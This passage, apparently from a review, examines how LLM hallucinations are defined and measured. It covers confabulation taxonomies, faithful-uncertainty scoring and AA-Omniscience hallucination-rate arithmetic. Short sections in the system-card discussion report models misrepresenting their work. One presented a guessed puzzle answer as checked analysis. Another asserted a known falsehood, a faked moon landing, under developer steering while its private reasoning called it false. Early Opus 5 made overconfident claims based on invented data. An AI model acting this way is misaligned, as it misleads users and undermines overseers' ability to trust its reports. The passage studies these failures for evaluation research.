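|---|---|
| any factual error | 40% |
| a confident or plausible error | 35% |
| output unfaithful to a given text | 21% |
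| output that contradicts itself | 4% |

None of the four groups is defined by what the model knew. The audit also covered whether researchers check if a model already has the knowledge before adding it. In 15% of all the papers, researchers concluded that models need outside information, and in most of these (11% of the total) they had not tested whether rewording the question removed the error.

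A survey of 24 first authors of such papers found more interest in the distinction than the papers suggest. Nineteen named the availability of knowledge as one of the most important dimensions for classifying hallucinations, more than for any other dimension. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. The sample is small, though the authors answered before learning what Kim and colleagues proposed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes an earlier audit of 103 publications, with a survey of 171 practitioners, that also found shifting definitions.

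### One right answer in any wording

Kim and colleagues propose defining a hallucination as a confident error, with confidence judged by wording alone. They then divide hallucinations into two types according to whether the model can produce the right answer under some other condition.

Let c₀ be the original prompt for a question Q, and let V(Q) be a set of other conditions. These combine rewordings that add no hints, different instructions, and different sampling settings. If the answer to c₀ is right, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, based on the answers to c₀ and to everything in V(Q):

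- *Semantic illusion*: at least one answer is right.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no answer is right, and at least one expresses doubt or declines.
- *Confabulation*: no answer is right, and none expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

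The earlier question asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, which is Punta Gorda. Suppose a model answers the original prompt with "Belmopan", and a tester then tries ten rewordings.

| Answers to the ten rewordings | Label |
|---|---|
| Belmopan 9, Punta Gorda 1 | semantic illusion |
| Belmopan 9, "I don't know" 1 | expressed uncertainty |
| Belmopan 10 | confabulation |
| Belmopan 8, "I don't know" 1, Punta Gorda 1 | semantic illusion |

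The rule labels the question rather than each answer, which leads to two odd results. The user who asked the original question received the same unhedged "Belmopan" in every row, but in the second row the rule doesn't count it as a hallucination, because the model expressed doubt in reply to a prompt the user never saw. Conversely, if the model declines the original question and names Punta Gorda in reply to one rewording, the formal rule makes this a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, although the model asserted nothing false. Kim and colleagues presumably did not intend this second result, since it conflicts with their definition of hallucination as a confident wrong answer.

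### Inviting the model to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues applied the rule to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled each question twice, first using three instructions that only asked for a short answer, then adding a fourth that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know". The table shows the labels with ten rewordings.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
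|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, but the models' original answers did not change. Under the rule, one expression of doubt in any condition is enough to change an error's label, and the new instruction prompted models to express it. For about 30 of every 100 questions, the model had answered wrongly without expressing doubt in every earlier condition, and the label changed only because of how the model responded when invited to decline.

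The result is still informative about the epistemic boundary. When invited to admit doubt, these models did so at least once on nearly all the questions they never got right. But the result doesn't show how often the invitation also made them decline questions they could answer. Those questions would keep the label "semantic illusion", because one right answer under any other instruction takes precedence over any number of abstentions.

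In the confabulations that remain, the model asserts a wrong answer even when it has permission to decline. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed 50.4% of these on average, compared with 35.9% of semantic illusions. Before the model was invited to decline, they had missed about a third of each. Selection partly explains the change, since the invitation removes the questions on which the model most readily expresses doubt. Results also varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

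On average, the same detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to responses that expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. A detector can therefore look effective on a mixed set of errors because it flags responses that already express uncertainty. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that use internal activations were best at finding confabulations.

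### Which errors can be corrected

The labels are useful in practice because they predict which errors a method can fix. Uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. With labels that included the invitation, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%.

This gap could be true by definition, because a semantic illusion is an error that some change of prompt corrects. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original prompt, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword the question. The reply is only partly convincing, because in their tests 13–17% of rewordings correct a typical semantic illusion, while none correct a confabulation. Almost anything that disturbs the output therefore has a fair chance of correcting a semantic illusion, and some gap would appear even if a method only drew a fresh answer.

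More surprisingly, methods that supply outside information corrected only about 20% of confabulations, although all confabulations are supposed to involve missing information. Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods often fail to supply the fact the model lacks. Faulty questions may also contribute. If a question's gold answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong whichever method is used. Kim and colleagues kept only questions with short, unambiguous answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

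### How many right answers are lucky?

A rule that accepts any right answer can be satisfied by luck. If each try has an independent 2% chance of a lucky hit, the chance of at least one in n tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten tries and 45% for thirty. The full tests by Kim and colleagues cross thirty rewordings with three instructions and five sampling settings, which gives 450 answers to each question. If those answers were independent, a lucky hit would be almost certain. They are not, because a model often repeats itself, but the rule's only protection against luck is keeping the number of tries small.

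Two earlier results indicate how large the chance might be. When Gu and colleagues asked a nanochat model questions whose answers they had not found in its training corpus, it matched the gold answer 0.8–1.5% of the time. In *Knowing Without Naming*, models had to name a word from its definition. On items they had failed 21 times, 20 more tries produced the right word for 11.2% of the English items and 4.5% of the Chinese ones. If every item had the same chance, that would be about 0.6% and 0.2% per try, and some of those successes must be words the model had stored. So 2% is probably too high for most open questions, though it is too low for questions with few plausible answers, such as which ocean the Java Trench belongs to.

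Rewording can also help a model guess the right answer. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) hid the subject in prompts of the form "… was born in …" and found that, for most relations, an older kind of language model predicted much the same answers as when the subject was visible, so the wording largely determined the guess. Trying many wordings may therefore produce different guesses, one of which may be right by chance.

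Kim and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that semantic illusions reflect real knowledge. One is that the rewordings didn't make the gold answer more probable on average, for either semantic illusions or confabulations. This rules out hints in the rewordings as the main explanation, but the model could still have guessed correctly by chance.

They also report that the labels are stable. Labels based on ten rewordings agreed with those based on all thirty at about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The room this leaves for luck can be illustrated with a simple model. Suppose that 55% of the questions are within reach and always yield a right answer within ten tries, while the other 45% can be answered only by luck, with a 2% chance per try. After ten tries, 63% of the questions count as semantic illusions and 37% as confabulations, close to the observed shares. After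 thirty tries, the shares are 75% and 25%, and the agreement between the two sets of labels is 0.72. If the chance of a lucky answer is 1% per try and 59% of the questions are within reach, the agreement is 0.85.

The reported stability is therefore compatible with a 1–2% chance of a lucky hit on each try. At those rates, lucky hits would make up 6–13% of semantic illusions after ten tries and 15–27% after thirty. The true figures are probably towards the lower end, because some facts within reach will take more than ten tries to appear, which also reduces agreement. Kim and colleagues also report that the share of confabulations that turn into semantic illusions levels off at 18–24% as the set of rewordings grows. Luck at a constant rate would keep converting them, so the levelling off is some further evidence against a large role for luck.

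Kim and colleagues call the confabulation rate an upper bound on the knowledge a model can't reach, since more rewordings can only turn confabulations into semantic illusions. That holds only if every right answer reflects knowledge. In the example, 45% of the questions are out of the model's reach, but it has a 2% chance of guessing right on each try. More testing therefore makes the estimate worse, as the confabulation rate is 37% after ten tries and 25% after thirty.

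Their best evidence is how often the right answer appears. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of thirty. If each try had a 2% chance of being right, four or more right answers in thirty would happen only 0.3% of the time, so luck at that rate can't explain the typical case. It could still explain cases with a single right answer, and a model guessing among seven plausible candidates would be right about 14% of the time.

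Requiring two right answers instead of one would make the rule safer. If each guess has a 2% chance of being right, the chance of a false label in ten tries would fall from 18% to 1.6%. Testers could also measure luck directly by marking each answer against the gold answer to a different question of the same type, such as another district's capital, since any match would be accidental.

### Opposite uses of "confabulation"

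The term "confabulation" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily, as when a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, that is a semantic illusion. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, such as "Belmopan", Kim and colleagues call it confabulation, while Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude consistent errors. Errors count as confabulation under both definitions only when the answers keep changing and are all wrong.

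Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the two usages of "confabulation" don't come from rival schools. Kim and colleagues defend theirs by citing clinical psychology, where the word means filling a gap in memory with a false account. Because the papers use the word differently, a result about detecting "confabulations" in one can't be applied to the other.

### Errors inside the boundary

The two studies also differ on what counts as knowing a fact. *HACK* requires six right answers out of six, while Kim and colleagues require one under any condition. A fact that a model gets right 15% of the time, about the median for a semantic illusion, would almost never pass the test in *HACK*. The model would give no right answer in six tries 38% of the time, and Simhi and colleagues would then attribute the error to ignorance. From eight answers, Aijaz and colleagues would label the fact unknown about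 two thirds of the time.

Despite this disagreement, both studies count some errors inside the epistemic boundary as hallucinations. When Llama-3.1-8B answered "Arctic fox", it had already given the right answer six times. It had grounds for "polar bear" and failed to use them, which is an ordinary error under the epistemic-boundary definition. The same is true of every error in the top row of *HACK*'s four categories, and of every semantic illusion except those where the model's right answer was a lucky guess.

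Kim and colleagues' rule also leaves out answers that the epistemic-boundary definition would include. When the model is invited to say "I don't know", the rule classes 68% of the errors as hallucinations and 32% as expressed uncertainty. Semantic illusions account for 64 percentage points of the hallucinations, and most of them are probably inside the boundary. In nearly all of the expressed-uncertainty cases, the model had answered the original prompt wrongly without expressing uncertainty, and no condition had produced the right answer. If failing under every condition means that the model lacks the fact, those original answers were assertions beyond its boundary, but the rule doesn't count them as hallucinations.

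## Stating as certain what the model is unsure of: faithful uncertainty and the 2026 system cards

Kim and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if its wording shows no doubt. But a model can give the same unhedged answer whether it would repeat that answer every time or give a different one on the next try. Yona and colleagues propose that the confidence a model expresses in each answer should match its intrinsic confidence, meaning how consistently it would give that answer. They call this *faithful uncertainty*.

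Yona and colleagues start from the claim that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts. However many facts a model stores, some questions will still fall outside its boundary. If every error counts as a hallucination, the model can reliably avoid hallucinating on those questions only by abstaining. Yona and colleagues argue that this would make models withhold too many correct answers, because they can't tell well enough which of their answers are wrong.

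### What a lower error rate costs

To estimate how many right answers a model loses by abstaining when unsure, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right and 25% wrong. They drew a confidence score for each answer from one of two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The simulated model abstained whenever the score was below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions also removed 52% of the right answers.

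The loss occurs because the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Before the adjustment, the share of right answers that score below x is x^1.8, and the share of wrong answers that score above x is (1 − x)^1.3. Going from 25% to 5% means keeping only a fifth of the wrong answers, so (1 − x)^1.3 = 0.2 and the cut-off is about 0.71. The share of right answers below that cut-off is 0.71^1.8, or about 54%, which is close to the simulated figure.

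Out of 100 questions, this model answers 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and abstains on 59, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong. If the 5% error target applied to the answers given instead of all questions, the same formulas imply that the model would lose about 97% of the right answers.

The simulated scores have an AUROC of 0.71, near the bottom of the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in the literature. They estimate that the loss is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95. These figures also depend on the shape of the distributions, so Yona and colleagues advise researchers to plot the whole trade-off between right and wrong answers.

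A more recent detector, *BEACON* (2026), is still within that range. It combines several signals from a model's outputs and reaches an AUROC of 0.81 across seven benchmarks, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored only 0.54.

Real models show a similar trade-off. Yona and colleagues plotted 2025 results from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the SimpleQA test. Most leading models declined few questions and made many errors. The models with fewer errors declined far more often, and none combined high accuracy with a low error rate.

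### Clear cases and borderline ones

The range of 0.70 to 0.85 comes from sorting individual answers into right and wrong, including answers to questions that a model gets right only some of the time. The linear probes of Aijaz and colleagues had a higher AUC, 0.89 to 0.95, but they were tested only on clearly known and clearly unknown facts.

Suppose a model always gets 20 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets another 60 right half the time. A score that ranks these three groups perfectly separates the first group from the second with an AUROC of 1.0. If the model answers every question once, it gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and 30 of each come from the group of 60, where all the scores are the same. There are 2,500 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 1,600 of these pairs and ties in 900. Counting each tie as half a win gives an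 AUROC of 0.82.

A model could therefore have a perfect signal of which facts it recalls reliably and still score in the range that Yona and colleagues regard as a sign of poor awareness. Some of the gap they describe may come from unreliable recall. Abstention is still a poor solution, though, because it gives up the most correct answers on borderline questions. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all 100 avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers.

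Yona and colleagues propose hedging these answers instead. The user still gets all 60 right answers, each with a warning that it may be wrong. They count a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the user to check, not a hallucination. They compare a model that hedges this way to a doctor, whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a possibility she is still testing.

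### Comparing the wording with the confidence

Measuring faithfulness requires a number for the model's confidence and another for its wording. For a claim A, Yona and colleagues ask the model the same question k more times and calculate

conf(A) = 1 − (number of sampled answers that contradict A) / k

The *decisiveness* of the claim, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give to A being true, judging only by how the response words it. In practice a language model plays the reader. The faithfulness of a response is then

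faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|

where the average runs over all the claims in the response.

Suppose we ask two models the earlier question about Toledo District, whose capital is Punta Gorda, ten times each. The first answers "Belmopan" six times, "San Ignacio" three times and "Punta Gorda" once, while the second answers "Belmopan" all ten times. The decisiveness values in the table are illustrative.

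| Response | conf | dec | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: "Belmopan." | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| First model: "Probably Belmopan, but I'm not sure." | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| First model: "Punta Gorda." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Second model: "Belmopan." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The only correct answer gets the lowest score, because the model stated it without hedging but would rarely give it again if asked. An error rate would count this answer as correct, whether it was a lucky guess or a faint memory. The second model's answer is false but gets a perfect score.

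Because the measure averages over claims, adding claims the model is sure of can hide a mismatch. If the first model followed its unhedged answer, "Belmopan", with three claims it was certain of, the faithfulness of the response would rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

A model that is nearly always confident would also score well by never hedging, so Yona and colleagues use a summary score that weights every level of confidence equally. A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on this measure, and they report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

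Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence, but their formula gives that value only for some such models. If a model worded every answer as a fifty-fifty guess, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75. That is higher than current models score, although readers would learn nothing from the hedges. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging as uninformative, so a high score should be paired with a check that the hedges vary with confidence.

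They argue that faithfulness is a more realistic goal than freedom from error, because a faithful output only has to match the model's own state, while an error-free one has to match the world. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) provides some support. Gabriel and Wang measured how concentrated a model's probabilities are on a few candidates for the first meaningful token of its answer. In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this predicted errors as well as, or slightly better than, checking agreement among ten sampled answers. The model's confidence is therefore available as it starts to answer, early enough to affect the wording. Gabriel and Wang note that the signal is of limited use for false answers given with high confidence.

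### Sure and wrong

The second model's repeated answer of "Belmopan" illustrates the main objection to defining hallucination as a mismatch between wording and confidence. The model's wording matches its confidence perfectly, so under that definition it does not hallucinate, even if its answer is false.

Yona and colleagues do not go quite that far. They define a hallucination as incorrect information given "without appropriate qualification". When a model is sure of a wrong answer, they call the error an "honest mistake" and consider it faithful, but still count it as a hallucination. They therefore define hallucination as confident error, and set faithfulness as the goal for models. In reply to the objection, they say that only more knowledge can correct honest mistakes, and that developers should keep expanding what models know.

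This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves out some answers beyond the epistemic boundary. If the second model learned nothing about Toledo District and names the national capital by default, it has no grounds for its answer. More knowledge would help with this one question, but for all the others like it, the model would do better to recognise that it is relying on a default.

How consistently a model repeats an answer may also be too narrow a measure of how sure it is. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of detecting errors on financial questions. Among answers that a model repeated every time, error detection using signals from its output fell towards chance, but a probe of its internal states did almost as well as it did on all answers. On one set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.15 higher than that of the best single output signal in each of three model families.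 At least some errors that look like honest mistakes from outside can therefore be detected from the model's activations. It is less clear whether the activations show doubt, since the probe may partly reflect how hard the question is.

Yona and colleagues welcome the search for better probes but doubt that any will find a signal of truth that works for all rare facts, because existing probes transfer poorly to new kinds of question. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to confess misconduct learned to report intentional violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally.

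Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Confidence*, try to catch some of these errors. They use the term *outside-boundary confidence* for incorrect assertions that a model makes with high statistical certainty. Output probability alone is a poor guide to such cases, so they combine it with a measure of how stable the answer is across several randomized runs. The combination outperformed scores based only on uncertainty on three sets of questions, with larger gains on hallucinations built to be difficult.

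The combination can help when an answer is probable but unstable. It is less likely to help with a default answer such as "Belmopan", which is both probable and stable. Outside-boundary confidence covers only incorrect assertions, so it excludes lucky guesses, even though they also lie outside the boundary.

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) similarly treats an answer as suspect when it looks confident but the model's epistemic uncertainty is high. It estimates this uncertainty from signals inside the network, in a single run. Yona and colleagues add that a model's wording should reflect why it is unsure. A single confidence score can't determine whether the model should say "It depends on what you meant" or "I do not recall."

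### What Anthropic counts as a hallucination

AI companies usually publish a *system card* with a new model to report the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported results on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering 41 topics. Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones.

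Anthropic calls the incorrect answers hallucinations, so in practice it measures factual errors while allowing the model to abstain. None of the three grades is reserved for hedged answers, and the test doesn't compare answers with the model's confidence. The definition in OpenAI's web summary of its 2025 paper requires confidence, which makes it closer to the view of Yona and colleagues.

Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it also had a 6% higher hallucination rate and abstained less. This is roughly the pattern Yona and colleagues describe, in which a model knows more but shows no clear sign of being more aware of the limits of its knowledge.

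The next model changed in the same direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The net score barely changed because right and wrong answers increased by about the same amount. If the extra answers came mainly from questions on which Mythos 5 would have abstained, about half of them were right. Faithful uncertainty would require Mythos 5.1 to hedge those answers, and the scores don't show whether it did.

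The scores also don't show whether Mythos 5.1 became better at recognising its boundary or only more willing to answer. Yona and colleagues warn that many supposed reductions in hallucination come from a change in how often a model declines to answer. They argue that a developer should demonstrate real progress by holding the error rate constant and showing that the new model gives more correct answers. This requires results at several levels of caution, but a single set of scores covers only one.

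A high rate of abstention can be misleading too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions in a 12-language factual test and "unsure" on 55.2%. The summary describes this as well calibrated. If the model answered the rest correctly, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. A reader would need to know how confident the model was in those answers to assess its calibration.

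### A guess presented as analysis

The best evidence on faithfulness in the Opus 5 card comes from a review of the model's training. Anthropic used automated tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. Claude models then read about 400 full transcripts, and a person checked the notable claims. The clearest concerning pattern was that the model stated final answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported, mostly in mathematics.

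In one example, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. It wrote in its private reasoning that the typical answer to such puzzles is B, and chose B "without clearer net". It then answered the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, although it had not checked this. Another task was to estimate how likely some code was to compile. The model settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explanation.

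In the puzzle, what the model stated clearly did not match how sure it was, even if B is correct. A test that graded only the final answer might have given the model full marks. The formula for faithfulness might have too, if the model answers B every time because it thinks of B as the typical answer. Anthropic could identify the guess only because it could read the model's reasoning.

Anthropic calls the number of such answers found in the review surprising but gives no rate, and behaviour in training may differ from behaviour with users. However, people who tried early versions of Opus 5 also complained that it made overconfident claims, some based on invented data, and later retracted them. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, check a draft of the assessment against internal records, and it reported that the draft understated the company's own measurements of these retractions.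 Anthropic revised the text and plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

The existing test of overconfidence had not revealed the problem. It measures whether a model, when asked for a command for an unfamiliar software tool, reads the documentation before running anything. Opus 5 scored almost perfectly, but looking up an unfamiliar command is a different skill from admitting that an answer is a guess.

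Anthropic also looked for mismatches inside the network, using a tool that translates activations into short plain-language descriptions. When the model invented facts, the descriptions often represented them as fabrications. This seems to contradict the argument that models cannot report hallucinations because they do not represent them, but the finding and the argument may concern different kinds of error. A model has everything it needs to recognise that it made up the output of a program it never ran, but may not have what it needs to recognise a misremembered date. The evidence is also preliminary, since it comes mostly from an early version of Opus 5 and from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged.

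A model can also be overconfident about questions that have no gold answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. After an exercise with teams of experts, Anthropic judged the model strong at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated how new small variations on existing work were. A closed-book test of facts would not detect this error.

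### Confidence that training can change

Faithfulness depends on the model's own confidence, so anything that changes that confidence can change the score without improving the model's knowledge. As noted earlier, post-training seems to make models less calibrated. Yona and colleagues add that it tends to concentrate a model's output on its most likely answers, which makes the model more overconfident. If the first model in the Toledo example began answering "Belmopan" ten times out of ten, its unhedged answer would become perfectly faithful even though the model had learned nothing.

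Instructions can have a similar effect. In a test of honesty under pressure, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 asserted falsehoods more readily than other recent Claude models when a developer's instructions steered it that way. For example, it claimed that the moon landing was faked while describing this as false in its private reasoning. If a tester measured confidence by repeating the same prompt, the model might well repeat the claim and appear sincere. Under the epistemic-boundary definition, this is not a hallucination, because the model has the correct information and contradicts it.

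Teaching a model to hedge is also difficult because training examples are fixed in advance, while what the model knows changes as it trains. If an example gives "I don't know" as the answer to a question about a fact the model has stored, it trains the model to express doubt it doesn't have. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of its own confidence.

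Yona and colleagues treat these problems as open research questions. They call for training methods that preserve the base model's signals and for examples that change as the model's knowledge changes. To detect shortcuts, they suggest changing a model's internal state directly and checking whether its report changes, or setting up games that reward it for judging its own confidence correctly. Until such tests are routine, a good faithfulness score won't establish that a model's hedges come from its own confidence.

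Models with a search engine still need this signal. Searching extends the epistemic boundary, but the model must still decide when its own knowledge is enough and what to believe when a source contradicts it. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which search agents looked up far more than they needed to. They add that a low error rate in such a system may reflect good search results, so testers should also penalise a model for looking up facts it already knows.

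Hedges are useful only if readers act on them. Yona and colleagues address a related objection, that people prefer decisive answers. They reply that their proposal does not apply to creative writing, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code in a long response without qualifying everything else. This answers the complaint that hedging is tiresome, but readers may still ignore the hedges. Yona and colleagues accept that the approach needs users who expect expressions of uncertainty and can interpret them. Their measure cannot test whether users do, because it relies on a language model to judge the wording.

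## Scoring abstention: what the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures

The net score in Anthropic's system cards comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate* for each model, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The rest of those questions are mostly abstentions. News articles often misreport the rate as the share of a model's answers that are false. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, it shows more clearly than an error rate how a model behaves when it lacks an answer.

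### Questions and grades

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 closed-book questions, which cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. For example, it added the court and year to a vague question about a contract-law case and discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

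The tested model has no search engine or other tools. It is told to give only the answer, and that if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then gives each response one of four grades. The table shows examples for a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the gold answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton.

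| Grade | Example response |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The model is not certain without checking a source |

The grader's instructions include examples of how to grade incomplete and hedged answers. One is a question about which version of NumPy, a software library, introduced a certain feature. The gold answer is 1.5.0, and the grader has to mark "1.5" incorrect because it is incomplete. In another example, a model answers that it is not aware who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grade is "not attempted" because the model answered that it did not know, so this kind of hedged answer counts as an abstention. A milder hedge, such as "probably Carl Ginet", would presumably get the same grade as the name alone.

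Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models scored 2 points lower on average than on the first version, and warns against directly comparing scores across versions. In August 2026, the company also replaced the grader, Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna, but the change had only a small effect on scores.

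### From grades to scores

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues define

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so the index is equivalent to setting the confidence target described earlier to t = 0.5.

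Models A and B from the first example each gave 32 wrong answers to 100 questions. Model A gave 56 right answers and abstained on 12, so its hallucination rate is 32/44, or 73%, and its index is 24. Model B gave 30 right answers and abstained on 38, so its rate is 32/70, or 46%, and its index is −2. A has the better index and B has the better hallucination rate, although both have an error rate of 32%.

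A reader can recover the error rate from the two published percentages:

error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

For Model A, this gives 0.73 × 0.44 = 0.32.

### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest effort setting, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference of 12 points is the percentage of all questions it answers wrongly. Since it fails to answer 21% of questions correctly, its hallucination rate is about 12/21, so even the top-ranked model gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right.

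Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, is third at 8%. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a model with about one billion weights was first at 1%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

Fable 5.2's result also comes from more than one model. Its leaderboard entry is labeled "Default Fallback", which means that another model answers some of the questions. For the earlier Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of them, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Each model has its own epistemic boundary, so the combined score can't describe either one exactly.

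### What 88% meant

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model ranked first for both accuracy and the index, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) also reported a hallucination rate of 88%. The model's accuracy was 54%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Of the remaining 46% of questions, it answered 88% incorrectly, which is about 40% of all questions. It gave a partial answer or none to the other 6% or so.

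The DeepLearning.AI article nevertheless defines the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". Under that definition, Gemini 3 Pro's right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the model's 88% hallucination rate as its accuracy. A month later, Gemini 3 Flash, a related model, had a rate of 91%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* and VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained that this did not mean 91% of its answers were false.

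The same mistake occurs with low rates. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. But the rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, so if it answered half of them correctly, it would get only about 2% of all questions wrong.

The last two columns of the table show error rates calculated from published results. The last column leaves out partially correct answers. The results for Fable 5.2 come from the newer version of the test.

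| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 43% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at the benchmark's launch, a third of GPT-5's. Yet an answer from Haiku was about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5, at least on questions this hard. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but it answered so few questions correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones.

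### When the two rates move apart

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the error rate on FACTS Parametric, another closed-book test, fell by 35% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate was 88% for both, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. These results are compatible because Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors by answering more questions correctly, but was just as unlikely to decline when it did not have the right answer. No model had an accuracy above 39% when AA-Omniscience launched, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have given wrong answers to at least 54% of the questions, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

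Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the opposite pattern. Its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, its accuracy was almost the same, at 55% compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 22%. Because accuracy barely changed, nearly all of that drop must have come from replacing wrong answers with abstentions or partial answers.

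A model can also improve on the index while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Anthropic's system card uses the same term for the same test but gives the rise as 6%, probably because it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions.

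### How close the rate comes to the boundary

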